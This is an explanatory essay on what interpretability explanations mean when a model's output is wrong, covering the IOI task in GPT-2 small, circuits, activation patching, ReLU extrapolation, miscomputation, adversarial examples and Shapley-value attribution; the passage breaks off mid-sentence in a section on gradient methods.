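# What explanations of a model's behaviour mean when the model is wrong

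## What counts as a wrong output, and what does an explanation of it claim?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies why a trained model produces its outputs. The models are neural networks, which are in effect very long formulas. Training adjusts the numbers in the formula, called weights, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the resulting rules, so researchers have to reconstruct them from the network's inputs, outputs and intermediate calculations.

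Many of the best-known reconstructions concern things that models do well, and an account of a success may not carry over to a failure. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that an explanation that leaves out a mistake cannot, by itself, show why the mistake happened. With a failure, there may also be no rule behind the output at all.

### Wrong by which standard?

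An error is an output that differs from a stated standard. The standard may be the truth, the training label (the answer given in the training data) or what the developers intended, and these can differ. Suppose a student asks a school's homework assistant, "What is 17 times 6?" The true answer is 102, but an annotator mistakenly typed 112 into the training data, and the developers wanted the assistant to give a hint, never the result. The reply "102" is then right by the truth and wrong by the other two standards. "112" matches only the training label. "Start with 10 times 6" is what the developers wanted, although it gives no answer to mark as true or false.

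Researchers who study hallucination, where a model invents a fact, judge outputs by whether they are true. Goal misgeneralization, where a model competently pursues an unintended goal, is an error only against the designers' intent. Experimenters turn whichever standard they choose into a labelling rule *y(x)* that specifies the correct answer for every input *x*. Zhang and colleagues define the model's choice *ŷ(x)* as the highest-scoring answer in a set of candidates *K(x)*, and count an error whenever *ŷ(x)* ≠ *y(x)*.

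Indirect object identification (IOI), a small sentence-completion task, has become a standard test case for explanations. A sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should end in "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and studied it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If it is negative, the model gives the wrong name a higher score.

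The experimenters chose the IOI rule. In GPT-2's training, the label was whatever token came next on a web page, and a web page could continue with "the barman". The set of candidates also matters, so an error rate means little without knowing what could have counted as an error. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names and found that GPT-2 small ranked the wrong one higher on 0.7% of prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked at the first word the same model wrote, counted anything but the expected name as a failure, and found a failure rate of about 20%. The two studies also used different prompts, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole gap.

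### Wrong is not the same as off-distribution

An off-distribution input is an input unlike those in the model's training data. It is tempting to treat such inputs and errors as one problem, on the thought that a model knows what its training data contained and nothing else. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue against this. Their examples include a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, and it can land in any of four situations:

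| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Input like the training data** | An unaltered photo of a cat gets the label "cat" | An unaltered photo of a frog gets the label "ship" |
| **Input unlike the training data** | A photo of a cat, brightened until it is badly washed out, still gets the label "cat" | A picture of a dinosaur gets one of the ten labels, none of which is "dinosaur" |

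A detector that rejects unfamiliar inputs would reject the washed-out cat, which the classifier handles correctly, and accept the frog. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives a classifier two scores, each with its own threshold. One is for whether the input resembles the training data, and the other is for whether the predicted label can be trusted.

The boundary between the two rows of the table is also unclear. As Guérin and colleagues raise the brightness of the test photos step by step, the classifier's accuracy falls from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, with no clear point at which the photos stop being ordinary. They say that the only data unambiguously inside the distribution are the training data.

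Explanations involve a second distribution, the set of inputs on which researchers worked the explanation out. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the middle of their IOI prompts, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then preferred "John" 23% of the time. The altered prompts are plain English, and it would be odd to call them off-distribution for a model trained on web text. But they fall outside the set of prompts that Wang and colleagues had analysed, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand what the model does with them.

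### What each kind of explanation would claim about "John"

Suppose, then, that GPT-2 small completes the sentence about the shop with "John", and someone wants to know why.

**Attribution** gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to one output. For an error, it is natural to score contributions to the model's preference for the wrong token over the right one, as *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does. If the logit of "John" exceeds that of "Mary" by 1, the model rates "John" about 2.7 times as likely. An attribution might divide that logit difference into +1.4 from the second "John", +0.3 from "gave" and −0.7 from "Mary". These numbers are invented, and not every method's scores add up exactly to the difference. The explanation claims only how much each word contributed, not what the network did with it.

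A **circuit** is a small subset of the network's components that, according to its discoverers, carries out the task. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a block called an MLP, which transforms information at a single position. The circuit that Wang and colleagues describe has 26 heads, and its main line runs as follows:

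1. Duplicate Token Heads register that "John" has already occurred.
2. S-Inhibition Heads ("S" for subject) pass this on, which steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name Mover Heads attend to the name that is left, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

On this account, "John" would mean that the second step went wrong, because the Name Movers copied as usual but from the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues trace some of GPT-2 small's errors to altered inhibition signals of this kind. That leaves open whether a circuit found on correct outputs contains everything that causes the errors.

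Other explanations are built from **features**. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to re-describe the model's internal activity in terms of features, which are directions that each respond to one recognisable property. Most of the IOI failures that Moghadasi and Ghaderi collected came from sentences in which the thing handed over was "the keys", and on those sentences a feature labelled as being about cryptographic keys was strongly active. They considered the explanation that GPT-2 small represented the keys as encryption keys and that this interfered with finding the right name, but rejected it because it failed their checks.

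An **attribution graph** shows which features influenced which others in producing one output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, compute it on a replacement model, in which features from a separately trained network, a transcoder, replace the MLPs. The graph's nodes are input tokens, active features, possible outputs and "error nodes" for what the features don't capture. The strength of an arrow is the activity of the feature at its start times the weight of the connection. For the IOI mistake, the graph might show a path from the token "John" through a "say John" feature to the output. That would be a disappointing explanation, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed and so cannot show why the network attended to "John" rather than "Mary". Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters for IOI because the output depends mostly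 on where the network attends.

The last kind of explanation is the **model's own stated reasons**. GPT-2 small is of little use here, but a modern chatbot asked why it wrote "John" may reply that it thought John was buying the drink for himself. This reply is more text from the same model, and it may be unrelated to the computation that produced the name. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way such models are trained favours reasons that sound right over accurate ones.

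### Faithfulness, and how researchers test for it

The distinction behind that last complaint, between plausible and faithful explanations, applies to all these kinds of explanation. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

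Nobody can check an explanation directly against a model's "true reasoning". *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) acknowledges that the field has no agreed formal definition of faithfulness, and argues that existing tests of stated reasons, which look only at outputs, measure a model's self-consistency rather than faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes only proxies for faithfulness, each with its own assumptions.

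Researchers usually test claims about a network's insides indirectly, by changing something inside the network and seeing how its behaviour changes. **Ablation** replaces a component's activity with something uninformative. Setting the activity to zero is the crudest option, and a poor one, because later components may rely on its normal average level. Wang and colleagues instead substitute the component's average activity over similar sentences with three different names, which keeps the information about grammar but removes the information about who is who.

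**Activation patching** is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. For the IOI mistake, we would run the model on a sentence it completes correctly, perhaps the same one with a different object in place of the drink, and save the internal activity. We would then run the model on the sentence it gets wrong, replace one head's output with the saved version, and check whether the logit difference moves back towards "Mary". If it does, that head's activity was sufficient to restore the right answer. Copying in the opposite direction, from the failed run into the successful one, tests whether the head's normal activity was necessary for the right answer.

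The two directions can give different results. If two heads must both work for "Mary" to win, and both have gone wrong, repairing only one won't restore the answer, but damaging only one in a good run will break it. Patching results also hold only for the kinds of prompts tested. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, add that patching one place at a time cannot in general show whether a head's measured effect would stay the same if an earlier head changed. This matters for errors because an earlier head may be what changed. Even a clean result shows only that a component matters. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish this causal relevance from the component's causal role, since the same effect can fit several accounts of what the component does.

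Circuit research defines faithfulness numerically. Let *F(M)* be the whole model's average logit difference over many prompts, and *F(C)* the same average when everything outside the circuit *C* is ablated. The circuit counts as faithful if |*F(M)* − *F(C)*| is small. GPT-2 small gets more than 99% of these prompts right, so a circuit could give the correct answer on every prompt the model gets wrong with little effect on its score.

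### How an explanation of an error can mislead

The output may be an **extrapolation artifact**, meaning that it reflects how a fitted function continues beyond its training data, and the model never learned a rule for such cases. For example, a straight line fitted to the heights of children between 5 and 12 might start at 110 cm and rise by 6 cm a year. For a 40-year-old, the line gives 3.2 metres. "Because each year adds 6 cm" accurately explains that figure, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the line encodes anything about adult heights. Neural networks do something comparable. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023) notes that classifiers will assign one of their known classes with high confidence to images that resemble nothing in their training data. If GPT-2 small were given an IOI sentence in an invented script, it would still score one of the two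 names higher, and an attribution method would still divide the difference in scores among the words.

A **method artifact** is a finding that the explanation method itself produced, for instance by putting the model into a state it never reaches on its own. GPT-2 small has what Wang and colleagues call Backup Name Mover Heads, which do not normally copy the name to the output but start doing so when someone ablates the regular Name Movers. Suppose a researcher ablates a head during the failed run and the answer flips from "John" to "Mary". The ablated head may have caused the mistake. Or the ablation may have activated a backup head that played no part in the original run, in which case the mechanism the researcher found is a method artifact.

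The explanation may also describe a **stand-in that disagrees with the model on this input**. For example, a circuit with everything else ablated may output "Mary" where the full network outputs "John". A replacement model can also disagree. The largest one Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. They had kept only prompts that the original predicted correctly, so this figure doesn't cover errors. To study a single prompt, they add correction terms that force the two models to match. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), describing the same technique, notes that the resulting local model behaves identically to the original only on the given input. The correction terms guarantee that it outputs "John" when the original does, so the match is not evidence that both reach that output in the same way. *Feature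 Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions more generally that the connections read off a transcoder are properties of the stand-in, and of the model only as far as the two agree.

Unusual inputs make this worse. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a request in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show where the model's response came from. The explanation can also depend on the choice of stand-in. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) find that many transcoder features vary from one training run to the next, except those that closely mirror a single neuron. Two transcoders trained on the same model could therefore give different explanations of the same "John".

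## Is there a real computation behind every wrong answer?

Two stand-ins for the same model can explain the same answer, "John", differently. Better methods may reduce such differences, but they would not settle whether a wrong answer has the kind of explanation people usually want. An engineer who asks why a model got something wrong hopes for a reason that will also apply to the next case, such as a rule the model uses or a fact it confuses with another. Philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about when a mistake has such a reason. The disagreement is easier to see in a network small enough to write out in full.

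### A network that squares numbers from −3 to 3

Many networks consist of units called ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Suppose we train a small network on pairs (*x*, *x*²), with *x* between −3 and 3, and training arrives at this function:

*f*(*x*) = 9 − 5(*x* + 3) + 2[ReLU(*x* + 2) + ReLU(*x* + 1) + ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(*x* − 1) + ReLU(*x* − 2)]

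Each ReLU adds one corner to the graph, so the graph has six straight pieces, which touch the true curve at the whole numbers. The last piece joins (2, 4) to (3, 9) and has the equation *y* = 5*x* − 6. Within the training range, the network is never off by more than 0.25. At *x* = 2.5, for example, it returns 6.5, while the square is 6.25. At *x* = 6, outside that range, it returns 24, while the square is 36.

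In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted *x*² on this same range with ReLU networks of twelve units. As they increased the number of training points from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of corners the networks used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved where the corners went. Outside the range there are no data to guide where corners go, so the last piece continues.

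The 24 can be explained completely. All five ReLUs are active at *x* = 6, and the sum is 9 − 45 + 2(8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4) = 24. The formula also correctly predicts that deleting the last unit lowers the output to 16. The argument that there is always something real to explain is that a network produces wrong outputs through the same arithmetic as right ones, and researchers can inspect and alter every step. This holds even when the outputs show no visible pattern. Turing (1950) described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict new ones, yet the program followed a definite procedure.

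So "the network computed 5*x* − 6" is exactly true, but it doesn't follow that the network has learned a rule for large numbers. If the target function had instead equalled *x*² up to 3 and stayed at 9 from there on, the training data between −3 and 3 would have been the same. The same training run would then have produced the same network and the same output of 24 at *x* = 6, though the right answer would have been 9. Training provided no information about the correct output at 6, so the 24 is no evidence that the network has learned a wrong value for the square of 6.

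### What networks do beyond their training data

The straight continuation in this example is typical of ReLU networks. They have finitely many linear pieces, so their outputs must eventually become linear along any direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves a stronger result for networks with two layers of weights trained by gradient descent, the standard method. Along any line from the origin, their output becomes linear soon after the input leaves the training range. The paper also shows that these networks extrapolate correctly when the target is itself close to linear in those directions. If the task had been "multiply by 5 and subtract 6", the answer 24 would have been right, and the network could have reached it by the same arithmetic, so the calculation at *x* = 6 does not by itself show that the answer is wrong.

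The theorem covers ReLUs, but many recent networks use smoother units. Rocha and colleagues warn against inferring a network's behaviour from that of a single unit. They measured a network of GELUs, a common smooth alternative, and found that its error grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU grows linearly on one side and flattens to zero on the other.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that other networks' predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs get further from the training data. That constant is the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. In our example, with squared error and evenly spread training points, it would be the average of *x*² between −3 and 3, which is 3. The proposed mechanism is that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weaker activity inside the network, so the constant terms in its formula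 dominate the output. The little squaring network doesn't behave this way because its units become more active as *x* grows.

These two patterns would call for different explanations of a wrong answer. If a medical classifier labels an unreadable scan "healthy", the label may reflect only that most training scans came from healthy people. A map of influential pixels would show this poorly. The label would still contain some information about the training set, though not about the patient.

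Training can also leave a network's behaviour outside the data undetermined. Suppose two copies of the squaring network each get one more unit, which adds a corner at 2.5 in one copy and at −2.5 in the other. The copies are mirror images of each other and the graph of *x*² is symmetric, so they are equally accurate from −3 to 3 by any measure that treats the two sides alike. But at *x* = 6 the first returns 25.5 and the second 24, and at *x* = 30 they return 157.5 and 144. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this underspecification, meaning that many different networks fit the data equally well and chance details of training determine which one the developers get. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test photos, but their accuracy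 varied more than ten times as much on artificially pixelated photos.

Because of underspecification, it helps to check an explanation against sister networks. If one network gives a strange answer and its sisters give other answers, an explanation that cites what "the data taught the model" must be incomplete, because they all learned from the same data. Agreement between the networks, however, doesn't show that their answer is right. Adding corners near 3 makes the last piece of the squaring network steeper, but as long as the corners lie on the curve, the slope never exceeds 6, so the output at *x* = 6 stays below 27. A hundred such networks could agree closely and all be far from the correct answer of 36. Rocha and colleagues found a comparable failure on a rippling target function, where groups of networks were confidently wrong about distant points even though the training data determined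 the values there, given the right family of rules.

### When does a network have an algorithm?

People who doubt that 24 has a deep explanation may concede the arithmetic and deny that the network follows any algorithm for this input. The claim needs a definition of following an algorithm. One candidate comes from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if there is a translation between the two under which interventions match. In symbols, with *L* for the network, *H* for the algorithm, *i* for a change made inside the network and *ω*(*i*) for the corresponding change to the algorithm:

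*τ*(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

If you change something inside the network, run it and translate the result with *τ*, you should get what the algorithm gives after the corresponding change.

Their main example is a task that psychologists have set for children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs, say two shapes and two faces, and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks whether the shapes match, checks whether the faces match, and then compares the two results. In a network that Geiger and colleagues describe, two units handle the first check. One computes how far the first input exceeds the second, the other how far the second exceeds the first, and both return zero instead of a negative number. The two units have equal values exactly when the inputs match. If we overwrite them with values from a run in which the shapes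 did match, the final answer should change as the algorithm predicts. In networks that learn the task by training, this correspondence with the algorithm appears only after researchers rotate the coordinates they use to describe the units' activity.

The answer depends heavily on how freely we can translate what a network does into the steps of an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and co-workers, which shows that if any translation is allowed, every network implements every algorithm, provided the network gives the right outputs for the task, is large enough to fit the algorithm, and loses almost no information in its layers. The translations are so contrived that Sutter's team could not get another neural network to learn them. Still, the theorem makes it harder to prove that a model "really" reached a wrong answer by a particular route, because a match under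 a sufficiently elaborate translation proves very little.

One response is that an algorithm is present only if its description holds over an open-ended range of inputs. If a child can compare pairs of faces but not pairs of arrows, we conclude that they learned at most a rule about faces. Geiger and colleagues hold a milder version of this view. They accept the permissive definition of implementation but say that a true claim of implementation may explain little. A useful explanation describes what the system will do on untested inputs, and for that the algorithm has to run on parts native to how the network works.

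For the squaring network, the description "it squares its input" fails this standard because it is nearly right up to 3 but useless at 6. "It returns 5*x* − 6 for every input from 2 upwards" passes, since it is short, uses the network's own parts, and makes perfect predictions over an unlimited range. An account of an error can therefore pass the test of generality and still describe something nobody taught the network. Examining the finished network can show whether a description predicts new outputs, but not whether training selected the network for behaving that way. Geiger and colleagues partly recognise this when they say that explaining unobserved behaviour, and above all how a system will adapt, requires knowing how it learns.

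Mistakes inside the familiar range raise a different problem. Suppose a network carries out the comparison algorithm on every input except one mismatched pair, which puts it into the state it normally enters for matched pairs. We can describe this network in two ways. The more natural description is that it misrepresents the pair as matched and therefore gives the wrong answer. The other is that it perfectly implements a different algorithm, identical except for a built-in exception for this pair. By the strict definition, the network runs the algorithm with the exception and has made no mistake in running it. Geiger and colleagues suggest possible reasons to still prefer the simpler algorithm, for instance that it predicts better or that the larger system treats the deviation as something to correct.

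GPT-2 small's failures on sentences about "the keys" can also be described in two ways. We could say that the model looks for the name that occurs only once and sometimes fails, or that it follows a slightly odder procedure in which "the keys" makes a difference. I expect most researchers would start with the first description because the procedure is familiar. The second is worth the added complexity if it predicts failures on new sentences about keys. If the failures follow no pattern and can only be listed, the second description is just a record of the errors.

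### A mistake needs a norm

Turing had already noticed that a machine's arithmetic doesn't contain its mistakes. He was answering the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, which he thought confused two kinds of error. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault that makes a machine behave differently from its design. An error of conclusion can arise only when someone attaches a meaning to the output, as when a machine types a false equation. He added that a machine might draw conclusions by scientific induction, and that we must expect this method to lead to wrong results occasionally. That description fits neural networks well. When the squaring network returns 24, no component has failed, and the output is an error of conclusion because we read it as the square of 6.

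Later philosophers have asked whether a computation can itself be incorrect, which they call miscomputation. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, sort such errors by the level of a system's design or construction at which they arise, and show that "malfunction" in the usual sense is only one type. Gualtiero Piccinini holds that any theory of computing machines must account for the possibility of miscomputation. In *The Importance of Miscomputation*, Piccinini gives the example of Intel's first Pentium processor, which got some divisions wrong because its designers had left entries out of a lookup table. Piccinini also distinguishes miscomputation from misrepresentation. A navigation system can calculate correctly from a wrong map, or miscalculate and still happen to give the right position.

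Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, disagrees. Suppose a component adds two input voltages and switches on if the sum exceeds a threshold. The threshold is high enough that both inputs must be on, so the component computes AND. Wear then lowers the threshold until one input is enough, and the component computes OR. On Dewhurst's view it computes OR correctly, even though the hardware is faulty, because the only rule a component can follow is the one its physical structure embodies, and that structure doesn't include what the designer wanted. If instead the designers made a mistake, as at Intel, the fault is theirs. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, similarly conclude that badly designed software may work correctly for a design that nobody intended.

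Tucker (2018), in *How to Explain Miscomputation*, keeps the notion of miscomputation by defining it as a mismatch between what a system computes and what it should compute. What it computes depends only on its internal structure and its inputs, while what it should compute depends on something outside it, such as a designer's intentions or its role in a larger system. Tucker describes three devices of the same kind that should return 0 when given two zeros. The first does. The second puts out nine volts, which is a different symbol, so it computes a different function from the first. The third is so badly broken that it puts out nothing and doesn't compute at all.

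I don't think it matters much who is right about the word. Dewhurst accepts that people usually mean mismatches of this sort when they speak of miscomputation, and only wants to reserve "computation" for what the system actually does. Both sides agree that a full description of what the system did would not include a mistake. An output is a mistake only relative to a norm, and a neural network can be judged by several. If the developers of the squaring network wanted it to square any number, then 24 is a design error. If they promised correct results only for inputs from −3 to 3, it is a usage error, because someone entered a number outside that range. Judged against the training examples, 24 is not an error, because none of them includes 6.

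Explaining an error therefore requires describing what the network computed, what it should have computed, and why the two differ. "It computed 5*x* − 6" covers only the first. A full explanation would add that the developers wanted squares, that a ReLU network can only produce straight-line segments, and that no training point lay beyond 3. Most of this is about the developers, the architecture and the data, so an investigator who looked only at the network's activity at *x* = 6 would not find it.

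It is also easy to confuse what a component should do with what it actually does. Wang and colleagues named some of GPT-2 small's components Name Mover Heads, a name that fits what those heads do in successful runs. In a failed run, the name describes what a head should be doing, and researchers have to check whether it is still doing that.

### Artifacts that carry information

A wrong answer may come from a learned rule or from an accident of fitting. In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued for another possibility, that some of the patterns behind a network's strange answers are artifacts. An artifact here is a systematic, repeatable pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world, such as lens flare. The flare isn't in the scene, but a photographer who understands lenses can use it to work out where the sun was.

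Buckner's best example comes from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the approximation overshoots, and adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. The overshoot helps locate the jump but is a poor guide to the signal's height. It might help a doctor time a heartbeat, but it could be dangerous if an engineer used the same trace to set a pacemaker's voltage. Both need to know how the overshoot comes about.

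The 24 is an artifact of this kind. We learn little from it about the square of 6 if we take it at face value. But suppose we know that the network is built from ReLUs, that its corners lie on the target curve, that its data stopped at 3, and that the target curves upwards everywhere. Then we can infer that 24 is too low, because a straight line through two points on such a curve runs below it beyond the second point. We can also infer that the target rose by 5 between *x* = 2 and *x* = 3. The number contains real information, but someone who didn't know how the network produced it would misread it.

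If the pattern behind a wrong answer is noise, explaining it shows only that the model is unreliable there. If the pattern is an artifact, it may recur across many inputs, and engineers can sometimes remove it once they know its source. Buckner cites the checkerboard patterns that image-generating networks used to leave in their pictures. Researchers traced these to a particular operation in the networks and reduced them by replacing it. To tell artifacts from genuine patterns, he suggests triangulation, which means studying the same data with several different kinds of network and trusting a pattern more if it appears in all of them. The squaring example shows a limit of this method. Different ReLU networks all tend to draw straight lines, so triangulation works only if the methods differ in whatever produces the artifact, and researchers may not know what that is.

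### Adversarial examples as a test case

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong answer. For example, researchers changed a photo of a panda so slightly that people cannot see the difference, and a classifier labelled it a gibbon. These errors at first seemed to be strong evidence that some wrong answers have no real computation behind them. On that view, the networks had learned only a superficial imitation of recognising objects, which worked on ordinary photos but failed on slightly altered ones.

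Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested this in 2019, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and went as follows:

1. They trained a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each training photo they picked a target class and altered the photo slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. A photo of a dog might now count as a cat, though people would still see a dog.
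3. They labelled each altered photo with its target class, so to a human eye the new training set was full of mistakes.
4. They trained a new network from scratch on the altered photos and these labels alone.
5. They tested the new network on ordinary photos with correct labels.

When the experimenters picked target classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test photos correctly, where guessing would give 10% and normal training gave about 95%. If the alterations were meaningless noise, the network should have learned nothing useful about real cats. In a harsher test, every class had a fixed wrong target, so all dogs, for instance, carried the same wrong label. A network that relied on what people see in the photos would then have got real photos systematically wrong, but the new network still classified 43.7% correctly. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a larger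 set of photos, the corresponding figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The experimenters concluded that the alterations contain "non-robust features", patterns that correlate with the classes in ordinary photos but that people cannot see and an attacker can easily change. In a companion experiment, they tried to remove such features from a training set. Networks trained on the resulting set were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary photos, as one would expect if the features had been useful.

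The result means that an apparently senseless error can come from a general pattern, one that helps a second network, with different weights, to classify photos that neither network has seen.

Several researchers replied in the online journal *Distill*. Eric Wallace argued that the experiment is a special case of distillation, in which one model passes on what it has learned through its outputs, even when those outputs are wrong. In his own version, which needed no attacker, he trained a classifier briefly, collected the training photos it still got wrong, and trained a new network on those photos, labelled with the classifier's wrong answers. The new network got about half of the real test photos right. The original team accepted the comparison with distillation in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), but did not think it undermined their claim, because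 non-robust features were the only thing their altered photos could have passed on.

Wallace's result seems to me more important here because it concerns ordinary errors. A classifier that labels a deer a horse is presumably responding to something that deer and horses share, and its mistakes as a group reveal much of what it has learned about both. But the result is about thousands of errors taken together. Many of them could still be accidents, and the result cannot show that any particular error reflects a usable pattern.

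Preetum Nakkiran's reply to the Ilyas experiment shows that some errors don't reflect a real pattern in the world. Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but have little effect on others. When he repeated the experiment by training a new network on these examples, it did not learn to classify real photos. The same classifier can therefore make two mistakes that look identical from outside, one due to a pattern in the world and the other to a peculiarity of its own weights. Both have a complete causal history, so an explanation that only traces that history, however accurately, would treat them alike.

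A later study comes close to the triangulation that Buckner asked for. The 2019 experiments used classifiers that learn from labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li, Yifei Wang and colleagues tested whether non-robust features are also useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture or recognising two versions of the same picture. The non-robust features were largely useless to these networks, while robust features carried over much better. That makes the non-robust features look more like artifacts of one way of training than like properties of cats and dogs that people happen not to see. They would still be predictive, though, and may be exactly what a label-trained classifier responded to when it made the mistake being explained.

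## What does an input attribution say about a wrong prediction?

Engineers usually start investigating a wrong answer by looking for the part of the input that caused it. Many attribution methods score each part by how the model's output would change if that part were missing. But a network that takes twenty numbers cannot run on nineteen, so the method has to replace the missing part with other values, and different replacements can produce very different explanations of the same answer.

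### How to remove part of an input

Suppose two sensors watch the same door. Each reads 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. In the training data the sensors always agree, the door is open half the time, and the correct output is 1 for open and 0 for closed. After training, the model computes this function of the two readings:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁ + 5*x*₁(1 − *x*₂)

The model is right on every training example, since *f*(0, 0) = 0 and *f*(1, 1) = 1. When the sensors disagree, it returns 0 for (0, 1) and 6 for (1, 0), but neither case appeared in training.

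Now take the ordinary input (1, 1). One of the most popular kinds of attribution, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way of dividing a team's earnings among its players. Here the features (the separate numbers in the input) are the players, and the model's output is what they earn. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a set *S* of features to keep at their actual values, and fill in the others from somewhere else, such as a fixed baseline input or randomly drawn training examples.
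2. Run the model on the spliced input. The output, averaged if there are several fillings, is *v*(*S*).
3. Add feature *i* to the set and record how much *v* changes.
4. Average this change over every order in which the features could join.

With *n* features, the result is

*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. With two sensors there are only two orders, so *φ*₁ is the average of *v*({1}) − *v*(∅) and *v*({1, 2}) − *v*({2}).

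The table shows two ways of replacing the values of removed features. Interventional values use replacements chosen without regard to the features that are kept, here the readings from a closed door, (0, 0). Conditional values, which some researchers call observational, use only replacements that occur together with the kept features in the data. If *x*₁ stays at 1, then *x*₂ must also be 1.

| Features kept from (1, 1) | Interventional *v* | Conditional *v* |
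|---|---|---|
| None | *f*(0, 0) = 0 | Average over the training data = 0.5 |
| *x*₁ only | *f*(1, 0) = 6 | *f*(1, 1) = 1 |
| *x*₂ only | *f*(0, 1) = 0 | *f*(1, 1) = 1 |
| Both | *f*(1, 1) = 1 | *f*(1, 1) = 1 |
| **Resulting scores** | ***x*₁: 3.5, *x*₂: −2.5** | ***x*₁: 0.25, *x*₂: 0.25** |

The interventional scores for the two sensors are large and have opposite signs, even though the sensors agree on this input and the model is right. This is entirely because the model returns 6 at (1, 0). If it returned some other number *c* there, the scores would be (*c* + 1)/2 and (1 − *c*)/2, so with *c* = 1 the first sensor would get all the credit and the second none. The training data do not constrain *c*. The conditional scores add up to 0.5 instead of 1 because they start from the average output rather than the output for a closed door. This does not explain why the two methods disagree, because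 interventional scores that also start from the average are 1.75 and −1.25, which still have opposite signs.

Other methods that remove features also query such points. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of an input with random parts missing, for example by dropping words from a text or greying out patches of a photo. It runs the model on each copy and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, counting copies more the closer they are to the original. The weights in that sum are the attribution. With two sensors, and 0 standing for a missing reading, only four copies are possible. If they all count equally, the fitted weights are again 3.5 and −2.5.

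Permutation importance scores a feature over a whole dataset. It shuffles that feature's values among the examples and measures how much the model's error grows:

VI*ⱼ* = Σ [ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ with feature *j* shuffled)) − *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ)) ]

Here *L* is the penalty for predicting *f*(*x*ᵢ) when the right answer is *y*ᵢ. If we shuffle the second sensor's readings, about a quarter of the examples become (1, 0), where the model returns 6 instead of 1. With a squared penalty, the average error rises from 0 to 6.25. The door model made no mistakes on the original data, so the shuffling caused all of that error.

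### Gradient methods

Gradient methods leave the input whole. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes very slightly, and for an image, researchers often display it as a heat map called a saliency map. At (1, 1) the gradient of the door model is 1 for *x*₁ and −5 for *x*₂. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight path from a baseline *x*′ to the input *x*:

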